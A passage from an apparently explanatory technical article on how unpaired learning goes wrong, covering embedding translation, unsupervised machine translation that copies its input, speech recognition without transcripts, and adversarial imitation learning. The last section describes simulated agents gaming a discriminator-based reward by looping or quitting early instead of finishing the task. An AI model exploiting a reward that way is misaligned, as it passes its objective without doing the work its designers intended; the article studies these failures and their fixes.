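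In the example above, knowing that −2 becomes 8 rules out the mirrored map. A pair at zero would not rule it out, because both maps send zero to 10. In practice, Shrestha and colleagues find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 × 128 pixels. The theorem requires the correct translation to be reversible, which excludes tasks such as turning aerial photographs into maps.

### Translating text embeddings without pairs

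An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Two embedding models give the same sentence completely different lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between two models' embeddings from unrelated collections of text. It combines several of the constraints above.

Each model has an input adapter $A$ and an output adapter $B$, and both models share a central network $T$. The system translates an embedding from model 1 to model 2 with $F_1$ and reconstructs it in its own space with $R_1$:

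$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad R_1=B_1\circ T\circ A_1$$

Discriminators push the translations to resemble real embeddings from the target model, and the shared codes from the two models to resemble each other. A reconstruction loss and a cycle loss preserve information. The last term, vector space preservation, keeps the dot products between pairs of translated embeddings consistent with the target space, which has much the same effect as the distance loss. A wrong map that satisfied all these constraints would have to preserve both the distribution of the embeddings and their geometry, and an irregular cloud of points probably has few such symmetries.

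Jha and colleagues trained on a million embeddings from each model. For each test text, they checked whether the translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 embeddings in its batch.

| Models | Cosine similarity to the correct target | Correct target is nearest | Without any translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0% |
| GTE to GTR | 0.75 | 91% | 0% |
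| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0% |
| E5 to GTE | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |

E5 and GTE derive from the same base model, so their embeddings already match without being translated. Only the other rows therefore test the translation. Accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 82% to 100% across all twenty directions.

Cosine similarity alone is a poor measure of whether a translation matches its source. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, translations from GTR to E5 had a similarity of 0.82, but the correct target was nearest only 1% of the time. Accuracy between unrelated models on these records ranged from 1% to 60%. The translations can still leak information. For the best pair of models, a separate program reconstructed text from the translated embeddings, and a language model judged that this text revealed information from 40 of 50 company emails.

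The ablations removed one part at a time from the translator between GTE and GTR. A mean rank of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 4,096.

| Version | Cosine similarity | Correct target is nearest | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| No vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| No cycle loss | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| No discriminators on the shared codes | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
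| No tuning of settings | 0.50 | 0% | 4,012 |

Every removal reduced the system to roughly chance performance. The untuned version failed just as badly with all its losses in place, so some of the other failures may also be due to unstable training.

Repeated runs confirm that training is unstable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between related models and 15 between unrelated models, each from a different random start. Between related models, 14 translators reached at least 80% accuracy and the other reached 72%. Only 3 of those between unrelated models reached 80%. The main results use the best of several starts, and anyone without true pairs would need another way to recognise a good run. Accuracy also depends on the amount of data: it fell to 1% with 10,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, though 50,000 were enough for 81%.

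*mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same alignment with linear transformations, a much narrower class of maps. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) examines whether an objective that uses no pairs favours the true map. For English and Chinese sentence embeddings, it did. A map fitted to true pairs scored 0.324, while the maps that the unpaired search found scored 0.304 to 0.313, so a better search could still help. The objective did not favour the true map for molecules and their text descriptions, so searching harder would not solve the problem there.

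## How do text translation and speech recognition fail without paired examples, and what prevents it?

Separate collections of English and French text do not show which sentences are translations of each other. A text translator trained on such collections often copies the source sentence, because a copy is the easiest output to translate back. A speech recogniser trained on audio and unrelated text can produce believable phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) that have little to do with the recording. Researchers prevent these failures by hiding the input's language from part of the network, restricting the possible outputs, or adding a loss computed from the input. All of these methods work much better when the two collections cover similar subjects.

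### Denoising, back-translation and a shared encoder

In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) trained a translator on two unrelated collections of sentences, for example one in English and one in French. An encoder turns each sentence into a series of vectors, one per word, and a decoder turns them back into a sentence. Both languages share the encoder and decoder but have separate tables linking words to vectors, so switching the decoder's table changes the output language.

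The simplest training task is autoencoding, in which the network reproduces a sentence from its own encoding. The decoder's attention mechanism gives it access to the vector of every input word at each step, so it can solve the task by copying the words one by one. Such a network would copy a random list of words just as well, so it has learned nothing about grammar or word order.

Lample and colleagues corrupted the input so that copying would fail. Their noise function $C$ deletes each word with a probability of 0.1 and shuffles the rest slightly, moving no word more than three places. For a sentence $x$ in language $\ell$, the encoder $e$ and decoder $d$ produce

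$$\hat x=d(e(C(x),\ell),\ell)$$

and the loss compares $\hat x$ with the clean sentence. To restore it, the network has to learn which words occur together and in what order.

Denoising never asks the network to move between languages. Back-translation does this in a loop:

1. The current model $M$ translates a real English sentence $x$ into French, however badly.
2. The noise function corrupts the French sentence.
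3. The network trains to recover $x$ from the corrupted French.
4. The same steps run on real French sentences, and the improved network makes the translations for the next round.

The target in step 3 is always a real sentence, so the network learns to turn poor French into good English. The system also holds the French translation fixed during this step, so no gradient trains the system to hide codes in it, as happens in CycleGAN. The first round needs a starting translator, and Lample and colleagues used a word-by-word dictionary they had derived from the same kind of unpaired text.

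The last component is an adversarial loss on the encoder. A decoder that has learned to write English from English encodings will fail on French sentences if their encodings look different. A discriminator therefore learns to identify a sentence's language from its encoding, and the encoder learns to make the two languages' encodings indistinguishable. Lample and colleagues acknowledge that matching the two sets of encodings does not match individual sentences with their translations, and they rely on back-translation for that.

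They tested the system on image captions. The table gives BLEU scores after the first round. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | English to French | French to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 27.48 | 28.07 | 19.32 |
| No noise | 16.76 | 16.85 | 14.61 |
| No autoencoding loss | 24.32 | 20.02 | 14.74 |
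| No adversarial loss | 24.12 | 22.74 | 15.13 |
| No back-translation | 25.44 | 27.14 | 14.42 |
| No pretrained word vectors | 25.29 | 26.10 | 17.23 |
| Neither of the last two | 8.78 | 9.15 | 6.24 |

Removing the noise hurt translation between French and English more than removing any other single component, and Lample and colleagues report that the network then only learned to copy. From French to English, it scored almost the same as the dictionary, which scored 16.77. This makes sense if the word vectors of the two languages are aligned, because copying each vector and looking it up in the other language's table translates the text word by word. But from English to French, it scored about twice as high as the dictionary's 8.54, so it must have learned something more than copying.

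After three rounds, the full system scored 32.76 from English to French, compared with 56.83 for the same network trained on paired captions. On news text, it scored 15.05, compared with 27.97 for the network trained on pairs, and did about as well as a system trained on 100,000 sentence pairs.

Without pairs, developers also have no direct way to choose between trained models. Lample and colleagues translated sentences into the other language and back, then measured how closely the results matched the originals. This score correlated with true translation quality at 0.95 when they used it to decide when to stop training, and at 0.75 when they used it to choose settings. A model that copied every sentence would get a perfect round-trip score, so the method is safe only if something else has already ruled out copying.

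### Why copying satisfies the round trip

In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) traced copying to the back-translation loss. That loss doesn't constrain the intermediate sentence, so the network can satisfy it with any one-to-one recoding it can reverse, even one that produces meaningless strings of words. CycleGAN's cycle loss has the same problem.

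Copying is the easiest of these one-to-one recodings, and it preserves all the information in a sentence, whereas a real translation may lose some. Copying also reinforces itself, because if the model copies an English sentence when it should write Russian, the next training pair has the same English sentence on both sides. The denoising task adds to the problem because its correct output is always in the language of the input.

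Lample and colleagues' decoder could output only words of the target language, so it could not copy most sentences in full. Kim and colleagues used a later system, XLM, whose two languages share one vocabulary of word fragments, so it could copy input words. In one example, it returned a Chinese sentence with only the punctuation changed. In another, it left three Russian words in an English sentence that ended "have been established by the dolphin". The Russian sentence was about identifying a woman who had given birth.

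The decoder copies more easily when the encoding shows which language the input was in. XLM normally marks each word with its language. When Kim and colleagues removed these marks from the encoder, the decoder had to rely on the separate instruction about the output language, and the Russian-to-English score rose from 4.3 to 11.9 BLEU. Some copying remained even in their best system.

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect in a toy experiment with two "languages", one of lowercase letters and the other of uppercase letters, with 100 sentences in each. A small network could bring the back-translation loss to zero either by converting the case in both directions or by leaving it unchanged. When the lowercase and uppercase forms of each letter started with the same vector, all ten networks learned to convert. When the two forms started with separate vectors, only two out of ten did. Every network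 reached zero loss, so the starting point alone determined which solution it learned.

Kim and colleagues list three remedies:

- The decoder may write only words of the requested language.
- Each language gets its own decoder.
- The encoder learns to hide the input language, for example through an adversarial loss.

They warn that these changes can weaken the sharing between languages that helps the network learn. A stronger discriminator is not a reliable substitute. In *Improvement in Machine Translation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ahn, Madhu and Nguyen (2021) trained a network to make awkward English fluent. It mostly returned its input, and giving the discriminator more weight produced seemingly random words.

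None of this prevents a model from matching a word to the wrong word in the correct language. For example, XLM translated the German *vier*, "four", as "eight". Number words appear in similar contexts, so they are hard to tell apart from unpaired text. A model that consistently swaps two of them can still recover every original sentence when it translates back. Kim and colleagues found that back-translation could not correct such errors. Similar spelling can help, but only if the languages share an alphabet.

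### Similar languages and similar texts

Kim and colleagues compared XLM with networks trained on paired sentences. The semi-supervised systems in the table were trained on both the pairs and back-translated text. All scores are BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Source language | Paired | Semi-supervised | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 43.6 | 23.8 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 30.8 | 12.0 |
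| Chinese | 26.2 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 14.2 | 0.6 |

Unpaired training failed completely for the last three languages, including the two with few paired sentences, where it would have been most useful. A semi-supervised system needed only 50,000 sentence pairs for German and 20,000 for Russian to outperform it. These systems date from 2020, so their scores do not measure what current translators can do.

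More unpaired text made little difference. With one million German and one million English sentences, the system came within about 2 BLEU of its score with 100 million of each. Using the same kind of text in both languages mattered much more. German-to-English translation scored 23.3 when both collections were news, 18.4 when random web pages replaced the German news, and 11.5 when United Nations documents replaced it. For Russian, the corresponding scores were 11.9, 6.9 and 2.3.

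The age of the news may also matter. With 1.7 million Chinese sentences from news websites, mostly from the same years as the English text, the system scored 15.1 from English to Chinese. With 28.6 million sentences from older newspapers, it scored 1.9. The older articles also came from different sources, so the experiment does not separate the effect of age from that of source.

A mismatch between collections can make a wrong translation optimal, as when CycleGAN erased tumours from brain scans. In text, a mismatch also damages the model from which translation training starts. XLM starts from a language model trained on both languages, and Kim and colleagues varied the amount of text used to train it. When that model was trained on only 10,000 sentences, no amount of later translation training produced a usable system. With 20 million sentences, translation training on another 100,000 was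 enough to reach 20 BLEU.

### When two collections determine a translation

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when translation is possible without parallel text. Its motivating case is translating sperm whale communication into English. It defines the correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give.

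The learner has a sample of source texts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a family of candidate translators $f_\theta$. It also has a prior $\rho(y)$, which gives the plausibility of an English text $y$ as a translation. A language model could supply the prior if its prompt described the source, since whales do not discuss smartphones. The learner picks the translator whose outputs are the most plausible overall:

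$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^m\log\frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

On its own, this objective has a degenerate solution, which is to translate every text into the single most plausible English sentence. The theory rules this out by assuming that translators are one-to-one. It also assumes that the family of translators contains the correct one. Copying the source text is not a problem if the prior gives untranslated text a low probability. The remaining risk is a wrong one-to-one map, and two simplified models of language show when this risk is small.

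The first model relies on nonsense. Some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are implausible in any language. If a wrong translator turns a real source text into one of them, the learner can reject it. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of texts that are nonsense, $|T|$ the number of texts in the source language and $|\Theta|$ the number of candidate translators. With 99% probability, the share of texts that the learned translator gets wrong is at most

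$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m,|T|)}\right)$$

The bound improves as the source language gets richer and worsens as the family of translators grows. If the family contained every one-to-one recoding, as the back-translation loss permits, $\ln|\Theta|$ would be at least about $|T|\ln|T|$, and the bound would give no guarantee however many texts the learner had. The guarantee therefore requires limiting the translator's complexity, which fits Galanti and colleagues' hypothesis that small networks tend to find the intended image translation.

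The second model relies on facts that both languages describe. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones, which state that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only Welsh word that appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only such English word, so *siarc* probably means "sharks". The other sentence with *siarc* then matches the one about sharks eating salmon, so *eog* means "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*.

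In the general version, the $n$ animals in the English text form a network of who eats whom. Each has $d$ links on average, and the source language describes $r$ of the animals. If $\alpha$ now measures how far the two languages agree about the links, the error is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d}+\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m}}\right)$$

More source text shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from ambiguity in the facts themselves, for example when several groups of animals have the same pattern of links. This term shrinks when each animal has more links, so a more complex language needs less common ground.

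Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed both effects in simulations with invented languages, one of which had only nine source animals. They do not claim that either model accurately represents natural language. The theorems also assume that the learner finds the best translator in the family, but this search can be computationally intractable. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the same problem for the codes that artificial agents develop among themselves.

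### Training a speech recogniser against unrelated text

Speech recognition without transcripts learns from audio and unpaired text in the same language. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models*, describe it as distribution matching, where the recogniser's outputs, averaged over all recordings, should follow the same distribution as the text. As in image translation, this doesn't determine which text belongs to which recording.

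Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition*, built the best-known system of this kind, wav2vec-U. It works as follows:

1. A network called wav2vec 2.0, which has learned from untranscribed speech to identify masked stretches of audio, turns a recording into 50 feature vectors per second.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. A change of group marks the boundary of a segment, and the system averages the vectors within each segment.
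3. The generator, a single convolutional layer with about 90,000 parameters, turns each segment into probabilities for the possible phonemes.
4. A pronunciation converter turns unrelated written text into phonemes.
5. The discriminator receives phoneme sequences from both sources and tries to tell them apart.

The objective adds three penalties to the usual GAN loss, none of which compares the output with what the speaker said. The first limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change, the second discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring outputs, and the third encourages the generator to use many different phonemes.

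In *Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out that the generator could satisfy this objective by producing the most common n-grams (short runs of phonemes) regardless of the speech. The diversity penalty wouldn't prevent this, since common n-grams contain many different phonemes. They raise this only as a possibility and don't report how often it happens.

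The generator's structure makes it difficult for it to ignore the audio completely. Because the generator is convolutional, if it ignored its input features, it would output the same phoneme everywhere except at the edges. To produce a varied sequence, it has to respond to something in the recording, but the objective does not require it to respond to the phoneme being spoken.

wav2vec-U reduced the phoneme error rate on TIMIT, a small English benchmark, from the previous best of 26.1% to 11.3%. On the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, it got 5.9% of words wrong. That figure includes self-training, in which a larger network learns from the first system's transcripts as if they were correct.

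### Predicting labels computed from the audio

Liu and colleagues tied the generator to the recording with an auxiliary loss in their successor system, wav2vec-U 2.0. They computed standard acoustic measurements, called MFCCs, for every moment of the audio and sorted them into 64 clusters. The cluster numbers $z_t$ serve as labels, which an extra layer has to predict from the generator's intermediate features:

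$$\mathcal{L}_{ss}=-\sum_t\log P_G(z_t\mid X)$$

A generator that discards the sound cannot predict the labels, so this loss pushes the generator to keep information about the sound. The loss does not force the phonemes to be right, because the prediction branches off before the final layer. The adversarial loss determines which sound is which phoneme.

Wav2vec-U 2.0 also removes the segmentation steps and controls the output rate through the generator's stride, the number of feature vectors it advances for each output. For each change in turn, the table gives the average phoneme error rate over eight runs on dev-other, LibriSpeech's harder development set. The rate can exceed 100% because extra phonemes count as errors. Real speech has about 10 phonemes per second.

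| Version | Outputs per second | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec-U | 14 | 18.8% |
| Pooling of neighbouring segments removed | 28 | over 100% |
| Same, with a stride of 2 | 14 | 18.5% |
| Pooling by cluster also removed | 25 | over 100% |
| Same, with a stride of 3 | 16 | 19.0% |
| Reduction of feature dimensions also removed | 16 | over 100% |
| Input normalisation added | 16 | 16.4% |
| Linear layer added | 16 | 15.9% |
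| Auxiliary loss added | 16 | 13.6% |

The auxiliary loss lowered the error by 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point. A wrong output rate or unnormalised input did much more damage. Training then failed to converge to a reasonable accuracy, which does not suggest that the generator satisfied its objective in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues found that only a little over 80% of runs converged even with the recommended settings.

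The benefit also depends on the labels. Without labels, the error was 15.9%. Acoustic clusters gave 15.2% with 50 clusters, 13.6% with 64, 14.8% with 100 and 16.8% with 128. Clusters of wav2vec 2.0's own features gave between 15.5% and 16.4%, and the discrete codes from its training gave 16.6%. Only one of the eight label sets, the 64 acoustic clusters, produced a clear gain. Because Liu and colleagues compared all eight on the same development set, that 2.3-point gain probably overstates the benefit somewhat. They report a similar trend in other languages. Their explanation is that too few clusters cannot cover all the phonemes, while too many capture irrelevant details of the audio.

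On LibriSpeech's harder test set, the full system reduced the word error rate from 18.0% to 13.9%. Self-training removed most of that advantage, leaving the old system at 6.5% and the new one at 6.3%. The new system kept a larger advantage after self-training on six other European languages, with an average word error rate of 15.3%, compared with 18.6% for the old system.

REBORN, a later system by Ni and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to refine the boundaries between phonemes. One part of the reward rises when a language model assigns the new phoneme sequence a higher probability than the previous one. The system could earn this part by producing common n-grams for any recording. Two other parts penalise it for departing from the previous transcript of the same recording or changing the transcript's length, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model near its starting point. These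 penalties keep the transcript tied to the audio, provided that wav2vec-U had already learned to match the two.

### When the speech and the text do not match

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Unsupervised Speech Recognition*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021) trained wav2vec-U on 960 hours of audiobook recordings and varied the kind of text used in training. They measured the mismatch between the text and the audio as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of four-phoneme sequences in the text and in the true transcripts, which the system never received.

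| Text | Divergence | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.006 | 20.3% |
| News | 0.079 | 21.8% |
| Wikipedia | 0.170 | 26.0% |
| Image captions | 0.264 | 31.6% |
| Books, 3,000 sentences | 0.248 | 25.9% |
| News, 3,000 sentences | 0.342 | 69.2% |
| Wikipedia, 3,000 sentences | 0.353 | 70.1% |

The error rises slowly up to a divergence of about 0.27, then jumps. The threshold was similar for recorded TED talks. Single phonemes and pairs did not distinguish the successful runs from the failures, so Lin and colleagues concluded that the adversarial training relies mainly on sequences of three and four phonemes. A small text sample also raises the divergence, which explains why training failed with 3,000 news sentences but worked with the full collection.

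Training on 300 hours of telephone conversations and their own transcripts, unpaired, gave an error of 35.8%. Replacing the transcripts with book text raised the error to 92.1%, or to 44.4% when the underlying wav2vec 2.0 network had also learned from telephone speech. With only 10 hours of conversations, training failed even with the matching transcripts.

Developers who lack transcripts cannot measure this divergence or the error. Lin and colleagues chose among training checkpoints using the probability that a phoneme language model assigned to their output. Common n-grams also score well, so this measure can detect garbled output but not fluent output that ignores the recording.

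### What the statistics must contain

Even perfectly matched collections determine the right transcription only if phonemes differ in their statistics. *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions. The first is that each sound depends only on its own label, in the same way at every position in the sequence. The second is that, in a table $\mathbf{P}_C$ of how often each label (column) occurs at each position (row), no column is a weighted sum of the others.

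Suppose a language has only two phonemes, *a* and *o*, and both are equally common at every position. A recogniser that swaps them still matches the text's phoneme frequencies at each position perfectly. If *a* instead makes up 80% of first positions and 40% of second positions, the sound that starts 80% of the recordings must be *a*, and a recogniser that swaps the two no longer matches those frequencies.

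Yang and colleagues train a model of how labels produce sounds and combine it with a language model, which gives a probability $q(x)$ for each sound sequence $x$. If both conditions hold and $p(x)$ is the true probability, they prove that the recogniser's error rate exceeds the best achievable rate by at most

$$N^2\,\|\mathbf{P}_C^+\|_1\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence and $\mathbf{P}_C^+$ is the left inverse of $\mathbf{P}_C$. Matching the distribution of the audio well enough therefore guarantees an accurate recogniser. They also construct examples in which the match is perfect but the recogniser is wrong because one of the conditions fails.

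The second condition holds only narrowly on LibriSpeech transcripts. The smallest singular value of $\mathbf{P}_C$, which would be zero if the condition failed, is about 0.0003. By a standard inequality between matrix norms, the factor in front of the sum is therefore at least $3{,}300\,N^{1.5}$. For a sequence of 40 labels, the two distributions would have to agree to within about one part in 800,000 before the bound guaranteed anything. The proof shows that unpaired training can work in principle, but not why real systems work with much poorer matches. Yang and colleagues checked the bound in simulations with three labels and did not train a speech recogniser.

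### From phonemes to syllables

The systems above need a pronunciation converter, which many languages lack. When Liu and colleagues trained wav2vec-U 2.0 on letters instead of phonemes, the word error rate on a single-speaker English dataset rose from 14.4% to 64.0%. Ni and colleagues used whole words and reached word error rates of 20% to 23%, but they had restricted the corpus to a fixed set of frequent words.

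*Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable-Level* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses syllables because there are fewer distinct syllables than words, and they are easier to match to writing than phonemes. Its system, SylCipher, cuts speech into syllable-like units, gives each a cluster number, and trains one encoder, without a discriminator, to fill in masked units in both speech and text. At test time, the encoder takes in speech and the text output layer predicts the syllables.

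This design has a degenerate solution of its own. The encoder can put speech and text in separate regions of its internal space and fill in the gaps in each perfectly, without learning which sound corresponds to which syllable. Copying in text translation had a similar cause, an encoding that revealed the language of the input. The theoretical version of SylCipher therefore limits the entropy of the encodings:

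$$H(f(Z))\le H(Y)$$

Here $Z$ is either a speech or a text sequence, with equal probability, $f$ is the encoder and $Y$ is the text. If the encodings kept all the information in both speech and text but occupied separate regions, they would also encode whether the input was speech or text, adding one bit and exceeding the limit. The paper proves that the best solution transcribes without error under further assumptions, if the language also meets the conditions under which the statistics determine the mapping.

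In practice, the system only approximates the limit, using a shallow encoder and replacing some encodings with entries from a fixed list. These rough measures may not enforce a margin as small as one bit per sequence, so a final stage directly compares how often each syllable occurs at each position and how often two syllables occur a given distance apart. The position frequencies are the same kind of information as Yang and colleagues' table.

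*Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to more languages. The table gives character error rates on LibriSpeech without a pronunciation converter. In the matched setting, the text is the true transcripts with the pairing removed, while in the unmatched setting it comes from other books.

| System | Unit | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
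| wav2vec-U | Character | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| REBORN | Character | 37.8% | 76.6% |
| Ni and colleagues' method | Word | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Matching of statistics only | Syllable | 35.5% | 57.7% |
| SylCipher before the final stage | Syllable | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| SylCipher | Syllable | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| SylCipher with self-training | Syllable | 17.5% | 33.3% |

Neither masked prediction nor matching statistics did well alone, but together they cut the error by 40% relative to wav2vec-U in the matched setting and by 17% in the unmatched setting. Systems with a pronunciation converter are still more accurate on English, with error rates of 8.3% to 13.3% on a similar LibriSpeech set.

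The choice of unit matters most in Mandarin, where one written character usually stands for one syllable. With tones included, wav2vec-U had a phoneme error rate of 76.2%, compared with 24.9% for SylCipher, or 12.2% after self-training. Most of that improvement came from using syllables, since matching syllable statistics alone gave 26.5%. After self-training, SylCipher also reached error rates of 23.5% on Cantonese and 26.5% on Taigi, but only when it was trained on both languages together; training on Taigi alone diverged.

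A recogniser that matches syllable statistics still needs similar speech and text collections. Wang and colleagues replaced part of the audiobook text used by such a recogniser with other material. Its character error rate was 33.0% with book text only, 39.4% when half the text was news and 42.8% when half was Wikipedia. With image captions, the rate was 37.0% when a quarter of the text was captions and 75.6% when half was.

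## Why can an agent satisfy a learned discriminator without finishing the demonstrated task?

In imitation learning, an agent such as a simulated robot learns a task from recordings of an expert. Adversarial imitation trains a discriminator to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and uses its output to calculate the agent's reward. The recordings pair each situation with the expert's action, so the discriminator can penalise wrong pairings, which the discriminators in unpaired translation could not do. The agent can still earn a high reward without finishing the task, because some reward formulas favour long or short episodes regardless of what the discriminator has learned. The discriminator can also recognise the expert by irrelevant details, and its reward then no longer guides the agent towards the task.

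### Turning a discriminator's output into a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard method, known as GAIL. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. Its occupancy measure records how often each pair comes up:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

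The discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less. Only one policy produces any given occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's measure must act like the expert. GAIL pursues this match through a game:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, and $\lambda H(\pi)$ is an optional bonus for varied actions. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the agent.) Training alternates between updating the discriminator and using reinforcement learning to raise the agent's total reward, where the reward for each step is $-\log(1-D)$.

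On simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. Behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to predict the expert's actions, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on that task.

The theory assumes that episodes never end. In practice, an episode ends when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the agent then earns nothing more. The discriminator receives individual state-action pairs, which do not show how long the episode lasted. The sign of the reward therefore affects whether a longer episode earns more.

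A second method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to recover a reward function that can train new agents elsewhere. Its discriminator has the form

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $f$ is a learned function of the state, the action and the next state. Its reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$. The table compares this with two other formulas, using natural logarithms.

| Reward per step | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
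|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$, AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise as behaviour becomes more like the expert's. But the first is never negative, so an extra step never lowers the agent's total reward. The second is never positive, so the agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

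### Looping instead of finishing

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* illustrates the first problem with three states: a start $s_1$, a middle state $s_2$ and a goal. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. Another agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and then to the goal.

The optimal discriminator compares how often each action appears in the two sets of recordings:

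| Action | Expert's share | Looping agent's share | $D$ | $-\log_{10}(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1\to s_2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.301 |
| $s_2\to s_1$ | 0 | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2\to$ goal | ½ | ¼ | ⅔ | 0.477 |

The last value of $D$, for example, is $\tfrac12/(\tfrac12+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$. With a discount of 0.99, the two paths earn

$$R_{\text{expert}}=0.301+0.99(0.477)\approx0.77$$

$$R_{\text{loop}}=0.301+0+0.99^2(0.301)+0.99^3(0.477)\approx1.06$$

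The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert never does, but the lowest reward it can give is zero. The detour delays the agent only briefly and lets it collect the reward for the first action twice. The totals use base-10 logarithms, as in the original example; another base would multiply both by the same factor.

Retraining the discriminator hardly changes the incentive. If the agent makes $n$ detours, $D$ stays at ½ for the first action and becomes $(n+1)/(n+2)$ for the last, so the reward for finishing is $\log_{10}(n+2)$. Finishing would earn more than another detour only after about $10^{15}$ detours.

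*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* gives a more general condition. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward $R$ for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn $R$, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one and earn $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Looping earns more whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.618. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it earns almost 50 times as much.

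This survival bias can also make imitation seem to work. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* tested GAIL's reward formula on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The discriminator was untrained and gave 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the agent earned the same positive reward at each step and received no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than behavioural cloning's. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned from the demonstrations.

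### Quitting early

With $\log D$ as the reward, an agent can gain by ending the episode before it has done the task. Suppose the demonstrated task takes 20 steps and the agent imitates it well enough that $D=\tfrac12$ throughout. With the same discount and base-10 logarithms, its total reward is about −5.5. If another action ends the episode at once, and the discriminator gives that action a 1% probability of coming from the expert, the agent's total reward for quitting at the first step is −2.

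This termination bias helps when reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode. *Addressing reward bias* found that agents given a constant negative reward and no demonstrations learned to reach the goal in an empty grid every time.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, which solves both examples once the agent imitates well. In the three-state example, stepping back has $D=0$ and so receives an unlimited penalty. In the 20-step task, perfect imitation earns 0 and quitting earns about −2. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. If $D$ is 0.1 at every step, completing the task earns about −17, so quitting is better again.

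*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) reports this problem in simulated traffic, where an episode ends if a car crashes or leaves the road. A more accurate discriminator lowered the average reward, which weakened the incentive to avoid a crash. The method adds an offset that changes during training to keep the average reward near a chosen target. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) shifts the reward in the opposite direction for robot manipulation, where success ends the episode. It subtracts the largest possible reward, which makes the reward negative at every step and gives the robot a reason to finish. Both adjustments require the designer to know whether a longer episode is desirable.

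### Learning a reward for the end of an episode

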